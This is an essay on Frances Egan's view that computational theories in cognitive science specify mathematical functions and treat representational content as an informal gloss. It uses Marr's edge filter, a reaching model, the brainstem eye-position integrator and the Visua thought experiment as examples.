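# Mathematical content and cognitive content in computational explanation

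## Vehicles, contents and what it is to compute a function

Cognitive scientists in the computational tradition explain an ability, such as seeing or reaching, by describing the brain as a system that computes. It receives signals, transforms them by some rule, and uses the result to guide behavior. These explanations usually combine mathematical terms with terms for things in the world, such as edges, places and objects. Philosophers disagree about how much the terms for things in the world contribute to the explanation.

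The philosopher Frances Egan (2014) takes one of her main examples in *How to think about mental content* from Shadmehr and Wise's theory of motor control, which divides reaching for an object, such as a cup, into three computations. First, the brain works out where the hand is relative to the eyes, using the joint angles and sensations in the arm, neck and eye muscles. It then subtracts that position from the cup's position to get a difference vector, which is the distance and direction the hand still has to travel. Finally, it converts this vector into changes of joint angle. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the cup is at (30, 20) on a grid in front of the eyes, the difference vector is (20, 15). The brain keeps updating both positions as the hand moves, and the reach ends when the difference is zero.

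A theorist can describe the subtraction in two ways. She can say that a brain region takes two vectors and outputs their difference, or that it represents the positions of the cup and the hand and works out how to move the hand to the cup. Both descriptions fit the same neurons, but the mathematical one would fit equally well a mechanism that had nothing to do with arms or cups. The second explains why this mechanism is useful to someone reaching for a cup.

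Egan calls the vectors *mathematical contents*. The cup's location is a *cognitive content*, because it comes from the domain of the ability under study. In her view, the mathematical description belongs to the theory of reaching, and talk of the cup is informal commentary that helps people follow the theory. She places Jerry Fodor at the opposite pole. He held that cognitive science is mostly about "intentional states as such", meaning states considered as being about something. On a view like Fodor's, a theory that leaves out the cup omits its own subject matter.

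### Vehicle and content

A street map is a sheet of paper that can tear. It also shows the station north of the river, and it is wrong if the station is to the south. Philosophers of mind separate these two sides of any representation. The *vehicle* is the physical state or structure, with its causes and effects. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, and it comes with a condition under which the representation is accurate. Egan calls this a satisfaction condition in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*.

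*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes mental representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other entities, often outside it. Their vehicles need not look like words or pictures. In lecture slides, Egan (2018) counts both discrete symbols and characteristic patterns of activation across a network as vehicles, though some philosophers doubt that networks have anything that counts as a vehicle.

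The division between vehicle and content raises a problem for content. The muscles of the arm contract because of electrical and chemical events, which belong to the vehicle. Egan says that a representation plays its causal role in virtue of its vehicle. It is then unclear what role is left for content. Fred Dretske, one of the leading defenders of content, expected a good theory to explain how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel".

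### An adding device

Philosophers usually explain the word "compute" with an adding machine. Addition relates numbers, which cannot be inside a machine, so Cummins (1989), in the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, builds his account on numerals, which can. Somebody presses clear, 53, plus, 47, equals, and the display changes to 100. The machine's literal behavior is a pairing, g, of sequences of button presses with displays. The machine counts as an adder because there is an interpretation, a rule assigning numbers to presses and displays, under which g corresponds to addition, meaning that whenever the presses stand for n and m, the display that follows stands for n + m. Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge, with addition as the upper span, the machine's transitions as the lower one, and interpretation connecting the two.

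Egan puts two mappings where Cummins has one. Her critic Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, states the resulting definition in three conditions. A system S computes a function F just in case:

1. a *realization function*, $f_R$, groups the physical states of S into types of vehicle, many physical states to one type;
2. an *interpretation function*, $f_I$, pairs these vehicle types one-to-one with the arguments and values of F;
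3. whenever S is in a state that the two mappings take to an argument of F, that state causes S to enter one that they take to the corresponding value.

Imagine an adder that holds each number on seven wires. The voltage on a wire is never exactly the same twice. Let anything from 4 to 6 volts count as high and anything under 1 volt as low. This grouping is the realization function, and it reduces an endless variety of voltages to 128 patterns of highs and lows. The interpretation function reads each pattern as a number in binary notation, with high for 1 and low for 0. So 0110101 stands for 53, 0101111 for 47 and 1100100 for 100. The device computes addition if the patterns for 53 and 47 on its inputs drive its output wires into the pattern for 100, and if it keeps step with the sums in the same way for other pairs. Where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the physical states of the inputs and $p_3$ is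 the output state that they cause,

$$f_I(f_R(p_3)) = f_I(f_R(p_1)) + f_I(f_R(p_2)) = 53 + 47 = 100.$$

Seven wires can represent numbers only up to 127, but addition is defined for infinitely many numbers, so calling the device an adder is a slight idealization. Egan accepts such idealization for any function with an infinite domain.

The labels on an adding machine do not determine what its states represent. Cummins imagines a machine with the wrong labels on its buttons and crossed wires behind its display. Its owner would have to work out what stood for what by looking for a mapping under which the machine adds. Somebody who dug up an ancient adding machine would be in the same position, turning the handle roughly at random until they found an interpretation under which its states were sums. For Cummins, there is nothing more to these states representing numbers than the existence of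 such an interpretation. As Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the definition allows more than one interpretation of a single machine.

Cummins is stricter than Egan about what counts as computing. He holds that to compute a function is to execute a program whose steps lead from the argument to the value. He therefore denies that a planet computes its orbit, although it satisfies the function that describes the orbit. Egan's definition doesn't mention a program, but she says in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, that a complete theory of an ability will specify the algorithm.

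Michael Kirchhoff objects in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that no such description can be literally true of a brain, since computational models are idealized and neural signals are noisy. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that the mapping from physical states to arguments and values picks out a real causal organization, even if the fit is only approximate. She adds that noise would disqualify laptops too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks laptops compute, but Egan concedes that Kirchhoff may be happy to deny that they do.

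A device like the adder thus has separate descriptions in terms of numbers, patterns and voltages. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) gives the best-known scheme for separating such descriptions, using a supermarket cash register as his example. At the level of computational theory, the register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits how prices should combine: buying nothing costs nothing, a refund cancels a purchase, and neither reordering the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might use Arabic numerals and add the smallest digits first, carrying where necessary. At the level of hardware, it does this with wires and transistors, while a child following the same algorithm uses a brain. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) report that Egan takes the top level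 mainly to specify the mathematical function. Marr also included the reasons why that function suits the task.

### The received view

The adder's states have content in an undemanding sense that requires only a mapping from the states to numbers. Many philosophers have thought that mental content requires more. Egan calls their position the received view, or "hyper representationalism", and sums it up in three requirements: mental states have their contents essentially, they can misrepresent, and a naturalistic relation fixes what they represent.

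Egan notes that a property is essential only relative to a way of sorting things. A cashier sorts banknotes by value, so a ten and a twenty are different types, but a paper recycler sorts by fiber and puts both in one bin. Value is essential only in the cashier's scheme. The requirement that mental states have their content essentially is therefore a claim about how cognitive science sorts them, namely that a state with different content, or with none, would be a state of a different type. Suppose that a pattern of firing that now correlates with the cup's location correlated instead, in a brain with other connections, with the source of a sound. Theorists who sort by what the pattern represents would count two types of state, while those who sort by its role in a computation may count only one.

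The requirement that states can misrepresent separates beliefs and sentences from mere signs. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree, but signs like these, which have what philosophers call natural meaning, cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a girl called Colleen. If her spots mean measles, she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she doesn't have measles, and is then false. Beliefs can also misrepresent, and on the received view so can the states inside the visual system.

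Defenders of a naturalistic relation think that a theory of content should not presuppose what it is meant to explain, so they want to state the relation between a brain state and a cup without words like "means", "refers" or "intends". Egan quotes Fodor's statement of this conviction: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." A mapping like the adder's is not enough, because mappings are too easy to find. According to causal theories, a state means X if Xs cause it and certain further conditions hold. According to teleological theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys, a state means X if it has the natural function of indicating Xs, typically a function it owes to evolution.

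### The frog and the fly

Both kinds of theory have difficulty with an animal as simple as the frog. In the 1950s the physiologist Horace Barlow studied cells in the frog's retina and found that one type responds best to something like a black disc, about a degree across, that moves rapidly to and fro. In a passage that Marr quotes, Barlow writes that when an intact frog sees the same thing, it repeatedly turns toward the target, jumps and snaps. He suggested that the cells were "bug detectors".

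The name already implies a particular content, but the state that triggers the frog's snap might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing. These mostly coincide in a pond, but they need not in a laboratory, where an experimenter can send a BB, a small metal pellet, past the frog, and the frog will snap at that too. The snap is a mistake if the state represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things, because the pellet is one. An edible beetle would separate the fly and food interpretations, since snapping at it is a mistake if the state represents flies but not if it represents food.

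The causes of the frog's state do not settle what it represents, because flies cause it, but so do pellets and the pattern of light on the retina through which each fly causes it. Appeals to function have not settled the question so far either. The frog's ancestors lived by catching flies, which were food and were also small, dark and moving. Egan observes that teleological theorists have at various times defended all three answers, that the state represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. She adds some odder candidates in the spirit of the philosopher W. V. Quine, such as undetached fly parts and momentary stages in the life of a fly, since a detector of either would feed the frog just as well.

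Philosophers call this failure of the relevant facts to select one content from several candidates *indeterminacy*. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts a theory as having this problem if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant only one. This test assumes only that a state does not normally have so many contents, so it can be applied without agreement about which content is the right one.

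Indeterminacy also threatens the possibility of error. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan argues that nobody can divide the frog's snaps into successes and mistakes without first saying what the frog's state represents. She takes the lack of an agreed answer as a reason to look for a different kind of account, though she also thinks it premature to write off the naturalistic theories. The same difficulty arises with reaching. A theorist may describe a state as representing the cup's location, but that state also correlates with the location of a graspable object and with a patch of light on the retina.

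## Egan's case that computational theories specify mathematical functions

The arithmetic of reaching is the same whichever of these things the state stands for, and Egan has argued since the 1990s that computational theories are about the arithmetic. In *Computation and Content* (1995), she held that such a theory describes a mechanism by a mathematical function, and that interpreting the mechanism's states as edges or places helps people see how computing the function could help an animal. In *Computational models: A modest role for content* (2010), she argued that people choose an interpretation partly for ease of explanation. Her 2014 paper distinguishes mathematical from cognitive content and treats mathematical content as essential to the theory. Her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends her account of content to everyday talk of beliefs and to perceptual experience.

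Egan's emphasis has shifted slightly since 2014, when she wrote that the states in a computational theory have their mathematical contents essentially. In the summary of her book, she stresses causes instead. She treats the mathematics as a compact way of describing how physical states cause one another, and sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". She still holds that a theorist who names the function has said something about the mechanism itself.

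### What a mathematical description adds

A *function-theoretic characterization*, in Egan's terms, describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. Her argument starts from how modelers work. Marr describes one component of early vision informally in several ways, but he treats the mathematical description, that it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, as the one that matters to the theory. Egan concludes that the function a mechanism computes determines what kind of computational mechanism it is. Two devices are of the same kind if and only if they compute the same function, whatever purpose each serves.

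The mathematical description also holds wherever the device is. Marr's filter would compute the same function on a planet where light behaved differently, in a brain in a vat, or in the auditory system. Egan finds it plausible that every sense has such a mechanism, because the mechanism only smooths a curve.

Modelers can also use existing knowledge of the function. Egan compares planning a reach to the task of a mariner who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to his ship, and from the port to a buried treasure. The mariner finds his course by subtracting the first vector from the second. A physiologist who learns that a patch of cortex also subtracts vectors can draw on what mathematicians and engineers know about the operation, including the various ways of carrying it out.

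The appeal to practice is not decisive, since vision scientists also group mechanisms by task and may call two circuits edge detectors even though they compute different functions. Egan's better argument is that the mathematical description has "considerable counterfactual power." Someone who knows the function can predict the filter's output for any array of inputs, including inputs from a world where the output would be useless for seeing. Knowing only that the device detects edges isn't enough to predict what it will do in such a world.

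### The theory proper

A function that is the same in every environment cannot explain by itself why computing it works in this one. Egan therefore puts more than the function into what she calls the *theory proper*, the part of a theory that she holds sufficient to explain an ability. It has five elements:

1. the mathematical function or functions that the device computes;
2. the algorithms by which it computes them;
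3. the structures that the algorithms maintain, such as an array of intensity values;
4. the processes that operate on these structures;
5. the facts about the normal environment that explain why computing the function there is enough for success.

In the summary of her book, Egan adds that a complete account will explain how neural tissue realizes the structures and processes. She calls the facts about the environment the *ecological component*. These facts include Marr's reasons why a function suits its task, and Egan counts what he called physical constraints among them. For example, matter is cohesive, so the disparity between the two eyes' images varies smoothly almost everywhere.

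Nothing on the list mentions representing an edge or a cup. On the Brains Blog, a reader named Wolfgang asked Egan how theorists could choose the relevant facts without appealing to representation. He argued that many things in the environment correlate with any one brain state, so choosing among them must presuppose an interpretation of what the state tracks. Egan replied that the theorist begins with an ability, looks for the properties that accompany its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track. Wolfgang answered that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it. Egan agreed that theorists describe the ability in representational terms, but denied that their explanation must therefore use such terms.

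Egan is right about the inference. A doctor looks for the cause of a pain because the patient complains of it, but she can describe the kidney stone she finds without mentioning pain. But Egan also grants that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic matter, and relevance determines what goes into the ecological component. So she cannot claim that the theory proper is independent of anyone's purposes. She has to claim that the facts in the theory proper can be stated without saying that anything represents anything, whatever led people to look for them.

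### Marr's edge filter

The input to Marr's filter is an array of light intensities, $I(x, y)$. The filter blurs the array and then measures how its slope changes from point to point. For the blurring it uses a Gaussian, $G$, a bell-shaped set of weights whose width is $\sigma$, so that each point takes on an average of its neighborhood in which near points count for more than distant ones. The Laplacian, $\nabla^2$, is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. A single set of weights does both jobs:

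$$\nabla^2 G(x,y) = -\frac{1}{\pi\sigma^4}\left(1-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

The weights are negative near the center and positive in a ring around it. They sum to zero, so a uniform patch of any brightness gives an output of zero.

The same calculation can be done in one dimension with mental arithmetic, using a row of six intensities with a step in the middle. The first operation replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbor, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbor, treating the row as if it continued unchanged at both ends. The second operation takes second differences by adding each point's two neighbors and subtracting twice the point itself.

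| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The second difference changes sign between positions 3 and 4, where the step is. Marr and Hildreth's model detects edges by finding these *zero-crossings*. A device could also compute the bottom row in one pass by applying the weights (1, 0, −2, 0, 1)/4 directly to the intensities. It would compute the same function by a different algorithm, which is why Egan lists the function and the algorithm separately.

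If the six numbers were instead the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, the calculation would be the same, and the zero-crossing would mark when the sound grew louder. Nothing in the table concerns light, so to explain seeing, the theorist has to add something about scenes.

The addition concerns blurs of different widths. Suppose a speck of noise turns a uniform row into 10, 10, 12, 10, 10. Without smoothing, the second differences at the three middle positions are +2, −4 and +2, so there are zero-crossings on both sides of the speck. Smoothing shrinks the −4 to −1 and moves the zero-crossings outward. A wider blur would move them further, but the zero-crossing of a clean step stays where it is. According to the theory, as Egan reports it, sharp changes of intensity that coincide at several scales usually correspond, in our environment, to physical changes in depth, surface orientation,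 illumination or reflectance. This contingent fact about surfaces and light is the ecological component of the theory of edge detection.

### Reaching

Shadmehr and Wise's model has three computations, and Egan gives each one as a formula:

$$f(\theta) = X_{ee}, \qquad X_t - X_{ee} = X_{dv}, \qquad f(X_{dv}) = \Delta\theta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the joint angles and the sensations from the muscles, $X_{ee}$ for the position of the hand (the "end effector"), $X_t$ for the position of the target, $X_{dv}$ for the difference vector and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in joint angles. The letter $f$ stands for different functions in the first and third formulas.

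Suppose that the arm moves in a horizontal plane, on a grid with the eyes at (0, 0), the first number counting units to the right and the second counting units ahead. The shoulder is at (40, −5), and the upper arm and forearm are each 30 units long. If the upper arm points straight ahead and the forearm points left, the hand is 30 units ahead of the shoulder and 30 to its left, at (10, 25). That is the first computation. With the target at (30, 40), the second gives

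$$(30, 40) - (10, 25) = (20, 15).$$

For the third, trigonometry shows that the upper arm must swing about 27 degrees clockwise, seen from above, while the elbow straightens by about 10 degrees.

A hand at (10, 5) that reaches for a cup at (30, 20) has the same difference vector, but its joints must turn by different amounts because the arm starts from another posture. A full statement of the third function would therefore need both the vector and the current joint angles as arguments. Shadmehr and Wise also have to account for how the hand gets to the target. It could take infinitely many paths, yet it usually moves in a nearly straight line at a smoothly changing speed, and it slows gently enough not to knock the cup over.

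According to Egan, Shadmehr and Wise treat all three computations as analog processes and assign them to networks in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex respectively. On her account, the ecological component for reaching would include the fact that signals from the retina, together with signals about eye and head direction, normally vary with the object's location, and that signals from the joints and muscles vary with the hand's location. Given these correlations, a mechanism that reduces the computed difference to zero will bring the hand to the object.

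### The eye-position integrator

When a person looks at something new, the eyes jump and then hold still. Michale Fee explains in *Neural Integrators*, a lecture at MIT, that the eye muscles work somewhat like springs, so without a steady command the eye would drift back to its resting position. But the neurons that start a jump fire only a short burst, at up to about 400 spikes per second for about a tenth of a second, and their firing rate follows the eye's velocity. Somewhere between these neurons and the muscles, the brain has to turn this brief velocity signal into a lasting position signal.

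In calculus, integration turns velocity into position. Theorists therefore proposed that a network in the brain must integrate, and according to *The performance of mind* (2026), physiologists found the network in the brainstem only about two decades later. Sebastian Seung modeled this network in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), and Egan uses his work as another example.

The simplest version of the model has one quantity, $r$, the firing rate of the network above its resting level:

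$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + wr + I(t)$$

The term $-r$ is the natural tendency of the activity to die away, which it does with a time constant $\tau$, the time it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. The term $wr$ is feedback: the neurons excite one another with strength $w$. $I(t)$ is the burst from outside. If $w = 1$, the feedback exactly replaces what leaks away, the first two terms cancel, and

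$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{I(t)}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(t) = r(0) + \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^t I(s)\,ds.$$

The rate is now a running total of the input. With $\tau = 0.1$ s, a burst of strength 20 that lasts 0.1 s raises $r$ from 0 to 20, and $r$ stays at 20 after the burst ends. Another such burst raises it to 40, and a burst of the opposite sign brings it back to 20.

Feedback of exactly 1 is too much to ask of living tissue. If $w$ differs from 1, then between bursts

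$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{-(1-w)t/\tau},$$

which has a time constant of $\tau/(1-w)$. For $\tau = 0.1$ s and $w = 0.995$ this is 0.1/0.005, or 20 s. The network thus holds a position 200 times as long as a single neuron would. People can hold their gaze in the dark for about 10 or 20 seconds, so the figure is realistic. But if $w$ falls to 0.9, the time constant drops to 1 s, and if it rises above 1 the activity runs away.

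In a real network, which has many neurons, $w$ is an eigenvalue, the strength of feedback in one pattern of activity across them. Fee gives the example of two neurons that excite each other with strength 1. If they start at rates of 30 and 10, their difference dies away within a fraction of a second while their sum persists, so they settle at 20 and 20. Any pair of equal rates is a steady state. These pairs form a *line attractor*, a line to which the activity returns, and a position on the line can stand for a position of the eye. Seung, Lee and colleagues (2000), in *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network*, built a more realistic model, in which each neuron is silent up to some eye position and then fires in proportion to it. Their tuned network drifts very slowly along a line of nearly stable patterns, so it only approximates a line attractor.

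### Recordings and wiring

Recordings from goldfish fit the model well. Fee reports that the firing rate in a region called area I steps up or down at each jump of the eye and then stays level, even in the dark, when the fish cannot use vision to correct a drift. A local anesthetic in part of the region weakens the remaining feedback, and the eyes then slide back toward the center after each jump, as the equation predicts for $w < 1$. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) adds that blocking synapses with drugs also shortens the time constant.

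The main objection to the model was the precision it required. *Robust persistent neural activity in a model integrator with multiple hysteretic dendrites* (2003) puts the tolerance of earlier models at less than 1 percent. The brain may solve the problem by continually adjusting the feedback. When an eye drifts, the image slips across the retina, and the brain could use the slip to work out which way to correct the feedback. David Tank and his colleagues tested this in an experiment that Fee describes. They fixed a goldfish's head inside a small planetarium, tracked one eye with a coil, and after each jump of the eye made the projected spots move as they would if the eye were sliding back. After about ten minutes, they turned out the lights, and the fish's eyes kept drifting onward after each jump, as if $w$ had risen above 1. Spots that moved the other way produced a leaky integrator. These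 results are hard to explain unless the circuit's feedback is adjustable and vision helps to set it.

These experiments left open whether the neurons are wired as the model requires. In *Electron Microscopic Reconstruction of Functionally Identified Cells in a Neural Integrator*, researchers found neurons in a larval zebrafish whose activity followed eye position, then traced those same neurons in electron micrographs. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) then mapped the surrounding tissue, a block of brainstem about 250 by 120 by 80 micrometers from a six-day-old fish. Software traced the cells, and experienced players of an online game corrected the tracings. The map has 2,884 neurons, some of them fragments without a cell body, and 75,163 synapses. In it, 540 neurons are strongly interconnected and form two groups, one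 that mostly serves body movements and one that serves eye movements. The eye group contains two loops, each made of three blocks of neurons that excite one another in a circle, and each loop mainly controls one eye.

Vishwanathan and colleagues then put the map directly into a model. They took the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ to be

$$W_{ij} = \pm\,\beta\,\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}},$$

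where $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, the sum is the number that $i$ receives from all sources, and the sign depends on whether $j$ excites or inhibits. They simulated the bursts that cause eye jumps and noted how strongly each model neuron's firing depended on eye position. The distribution of these sensitivities was close to the one in calcium imaging, a method that shows neural activity as changes in fluorescence, from other zebrafish. Because the fish were different, the researchers could compare only populations and not single neurons. When they replaced the real synapses with places where two neurons merely came close to each other, the match was poor. It also failed when they shuffled the connections within the whole eye group, but it largely survived shuffling within each of two blocks.

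The study is good evidence for feedback loops of the right general shape. It is weaker evidence that the feedback has the right strength, because the researchers set the scale factor $\beta$ so that activity would persist. Electron micrographs show the number of synapses, but the researchers had to assume that all synapses are equally strong. Two results also complicate the simple picture. First, the best fit gave a time constant of about 1 s for single neurons. With $\tau = 1$ s, feedback of 0.95 is enough for a memory of 20 s, so the feedback needs to be only a tenth as precise. Second, the network has two slow patterns of activity where the equation has one, perhaps one for turning both eyes the same way and one for turning them in opposite directions. The brainstem of this fish is closer to a pair of weakly coupled integrators than to a single one, and a critic can add that it only approximates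 integration.

Larger maps may remove some of the guesswork. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset covering the brain and upper spinal cord of a seven-day-old zebrafish. It contains more than 180,000 cell bodies, with genetic labels that show which neurons excite and which inhibit. Vishwanathan and colleagues had to infer this from earlier work. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, describes a draft map of about 140,000 neurons with activity data, which should allow neuron-by-neuron comparisons.

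This history matters to Egan because researchers agreed on the function long before they agreed on the mechanism, for which they still have more than one candidate. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, found a family of line-attractor models that differ in their balance of excitation and inhibition. The 2003 model of the integrator gets its stability partly from switch-like compartments in the branches of each neuron. All of these models count as integrators, which illustrates why the mathematical description is useful and why Egan also needs the algorithm and the neural realization in her theory proper.

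Integration also has many uses outside eye control. *A brainstem integrator for self-location memory and positional homeostasis in zebrafish* (Yang, Zwart and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that helps the fish remember where its whole body is. Fee mentions monkey neurons that fire faster as the animal watches moving dots and decides which way most of them are going. Fee also mentions desert ants, which wander in search of food and then run straight home. If an experimenter moves an ant after it has found food, it runs in the direction that would have led home from the original spot. A theorist who knows how one integrator leaks or runs away can look for the same faults in the others.

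### Mirroring the relation between velocity and position

Shagrir looks at the same circuit and thinks that the mathematics explains eye control only because it matches something outside the network. In *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018), Shagrir argues that computational neuroscientists assume that the functions the nervous system computes mirror relations in the part of the world it deals with. The eye-movement system is one of his standard examples, along with Marr's edge detection and a Bayesian model of causal reasoning. If $v$ is the velocity of the eye and $e$ its position, then

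$$e(t) = e(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds.$$

The network's input and firing rate are related in the same way, apart from a constant. If we map the input to velocity and the firing rate to position, the relation inside the brain matches the relation outside it. According to Shagrir, this match is why integration is the appropriate function here and squaring or averaging the input would not be.

The history of the integrator supports part of this. Before anyone had located the network, theorists inferred what it had to compute from the relation between velocity and position, and Shagrir says that one role of the mirroring assumption is to help researchers discover functions this way. Egan can agree, since a method of discovery need not appear in the finished theory. The assumption's explanatory role is harder for her to accommodate, because a theory of gaze would be incomplete if it didn't explain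 why integration is the right operation.

But a match of this kind explains little by itself. Egan objects to accounts that base representation on structural similarity because such similarities are easy to find. The integrator's firing rate is related to its input in the same way that the water level in a bathtub is related to the flow from the tap, or a debt to the rate of borrowing. The network's connections are what tie it to eyes rather than bathtubs. It receives input from the burst neurons that drive the eye's jumps, and it sends output to the neurons that control the eye muscles.

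Egan puts these connections and the correlations they produce into the ecological component. Together with the fact that position is the integral of velocity, they complete the explanation of steady gaze. The burst is proportional to the eye's velocity, and the network adds it up, so the total is proportional to the eye's new position. A spring-like muscle needs a pull proportional to the position to stay there. This explanation includes no claim that the network represents the eye.

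The ecological component can explain what Shagrir's account explains, but only if it includes the relation between velocity and position. When Egan describes the component, she mostly mentions correlations between an internal structure and a property in the environment. Separate correlations of the burst with velocity and of the sustained firing with position would not show why integration is the function that links them. Her definition allows the component to include the relation, because she asks for whatever facts explain why computing the function is enough for success. But then her theory includes Shagrir's mirroring, and they disagree only about whether to call it representation.

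They also disagree about what makes the network a computer. In a 2014 abstract, Shagrir suggests that "computation" in these fields just means a process that models another domain. He and Jens Harbecke argue in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (2019) that a system's context helps determine what it computes. Suppose a surgeon disconnected the integrator from the eye and fed it a signal that was not the rate of change of anything. For Egan, it would still integrate. If computing means modeling something else, it would no longer be computing, though its firing rate would still rise and fall with the total of its input. Shagrir has a separate argument for the role of content, based on logic gates that fit more than one function, but the integrator alone gives no reason to prefer his usage. Physiologists who study a slice of brainstem in a dish, with no eye attached,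 can ask whether it still integrates and use the equation to decide what to measure.

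## Egan's case that ordinary content is a gloss on the theory

A slice of brainstem that keeps integrating in a dish is no longer holding an eye still, so a physiologist would have little reason to say that its firing represents eye position. Egan thinks that cognitive content can always change or disappear in this way while the mechanism stays the same. She therefore assigns statements like "this structure represents an edge" to an *intentional gloss*, an informal description of the mechanism as representing things in the world, which accompanies the theory but is not part of it.

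Egan directs her argument at the received view, on which the states in a computational theory have content in a strong sense. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The states that a computational theory posits have content in the strong sense only if their content helps to make them the types of state they are, and only if a naturalistic relation fixes that content without help from anyone's interests.
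2. Cognitive content does not help to make a state the type of state it is.
3. No naturalistic relation fixes cognitive content by itself, because the interests of those who explain also play a part.
4. The theory proper explains the ability without mentioning cognitive content.
5. Therefore, cognitive content lies outside the theory proper.

If the states could have had other contents, or if interests help determine their contents, then the states lack content in the strong sense. It doesn't follow that a theory shouldn't refer to content. A theory of the tides refers to the moon's distance from the earth, even though the moon would still be the moon if it were further away. Egan therefore also needs the claim that the theory proper is sufficient without content, and that claim rests on cases such as Marr's edge filter and the eye-position integrator.

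Because content depends partly on researchers' interests, Egan has a further reason to keep it out of the theory. She holds that the computational sciences aim to provide a foundation for the study of mind, and so should not presuppose meaning. If a theory of vision included claims about content that depended partly on what vision scientists wanted to know, it would explain one set of mental states by appealing to another. Borrowing a word from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, Egan says that such pragmatic elements are safely "quarantined" in the gloss.

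### Visua and Twin Visua

Egan supports the claim that cognitive content is not essential by imagining the same mechanism in different settings. If Marr's filter were part of the auditory system, theorists would assign its states contents about sound. If a creature's normal surroundings were like an Ames room, a room with distorted proportions that looks ordinary from one viewpoint, the filter might not help the creature see, and theorists might assign its states no cognitive content. Its mathematical content would stay the same in both cases.

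Her longest example, adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal, is about an imaginary mechanism called Visua. It computes the depth of nearby objects and surfaces from the disparity of points in the retinal image. Its states vary with changes in depth, and the theorist describing it says it represents edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on another planet, Twin Earth, so it runs the same algorithms and computes the same functions. But light behaves differently on Twin Earth, and Twin Visua's states vary with shadows rather than with the boundaries of objects. Tracking shadows helps the creatures of Twin Earth see what is where around them, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

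The theorist has written a popular textbook on edge detection, and her editor at MIT Press asks for a new edition to sell on both planets. Her account of the functions, algorithms and hardware applies to both mechanisms, but her account of what they represent doesn't, because Visua doesn't track shadows and Twin Visua doesn't track edges. So she invents a more general property, "edgedow", that covers edges and shadows, and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows.

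Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers complain that the book is less "user-friendly" than the old one. They have to learn strange new words, and they need an appendix for each planet to get from edgedows back to their original questions about seeing. The editor had hoped to follow this edition with an intergalactic one specifying what Visua represents in any environment. She drops the idea and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet, to go with a single account of the mechanism.

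The intergalactic edition would have required narrow content, meaning content that every physical duplicate of a system must share. The content "edgedow" is not narrow, because a duplicate's states on a third planet might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow, and the theorist would then need another word. Segal defends narrow content and, as Egan acknowledges, would not accept the conclusions she draws from the example.

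### What the story assumes

In *Explaining Representation*, a reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen, Egan explains that the story illustrates how one computational mechanism can have different contents in different environments. She adds that claims about how a theory sorts its states require a close look at actual models and at what they imply for circumstances that never arise. This standard is sensible, but Visua is not an actual model, and the story includes an assumption that her opponents reject.

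Egan assumes that physical duplicates that compute the same function are, for the purposes of cognitive science, mechanisms of the same kind. She can stipulate that the two mechanisms are duplicates, but that doesn't establish that they are of the same kind. Orlandi (2026) objects in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, that this assumption begs the question. The auditory system may well compute the same function as the visual system, but whether their states belong to the same kind remains open. Orlandi compares an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

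Both ways of sorting barometers are useful. Sorting them by how they respond to pressure lets one account cover both the altimeter and the tire gauge, and predict what each would do in the other's place. Sorting them by use matters to a pilot, who needs an altimeter rather than a tire gauge. Orlandi is therefore right that the barometer example cannot establish how cognitive science sorts its states. Egan has to rely on her independent reasons for sorting by mathematical function, which are the practice of modelers and the predictions that a mathematical description allows. Shagrir even doubts that theorists can always tell which function a mechanism computes without looking at its cognitive content.

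The textbook episode supports a different claim, that interests help to fix content. This claim does not depend on how anyone sorts mechanisms. On Earth, a theorist could say that Visua represents edges or that it represents edgedows. Egan calls edgedow "no less kosher, from a naturalistic perspective, than edge". The causal facts allow both, and the theorist chooses edges because readers on Earth care about them.

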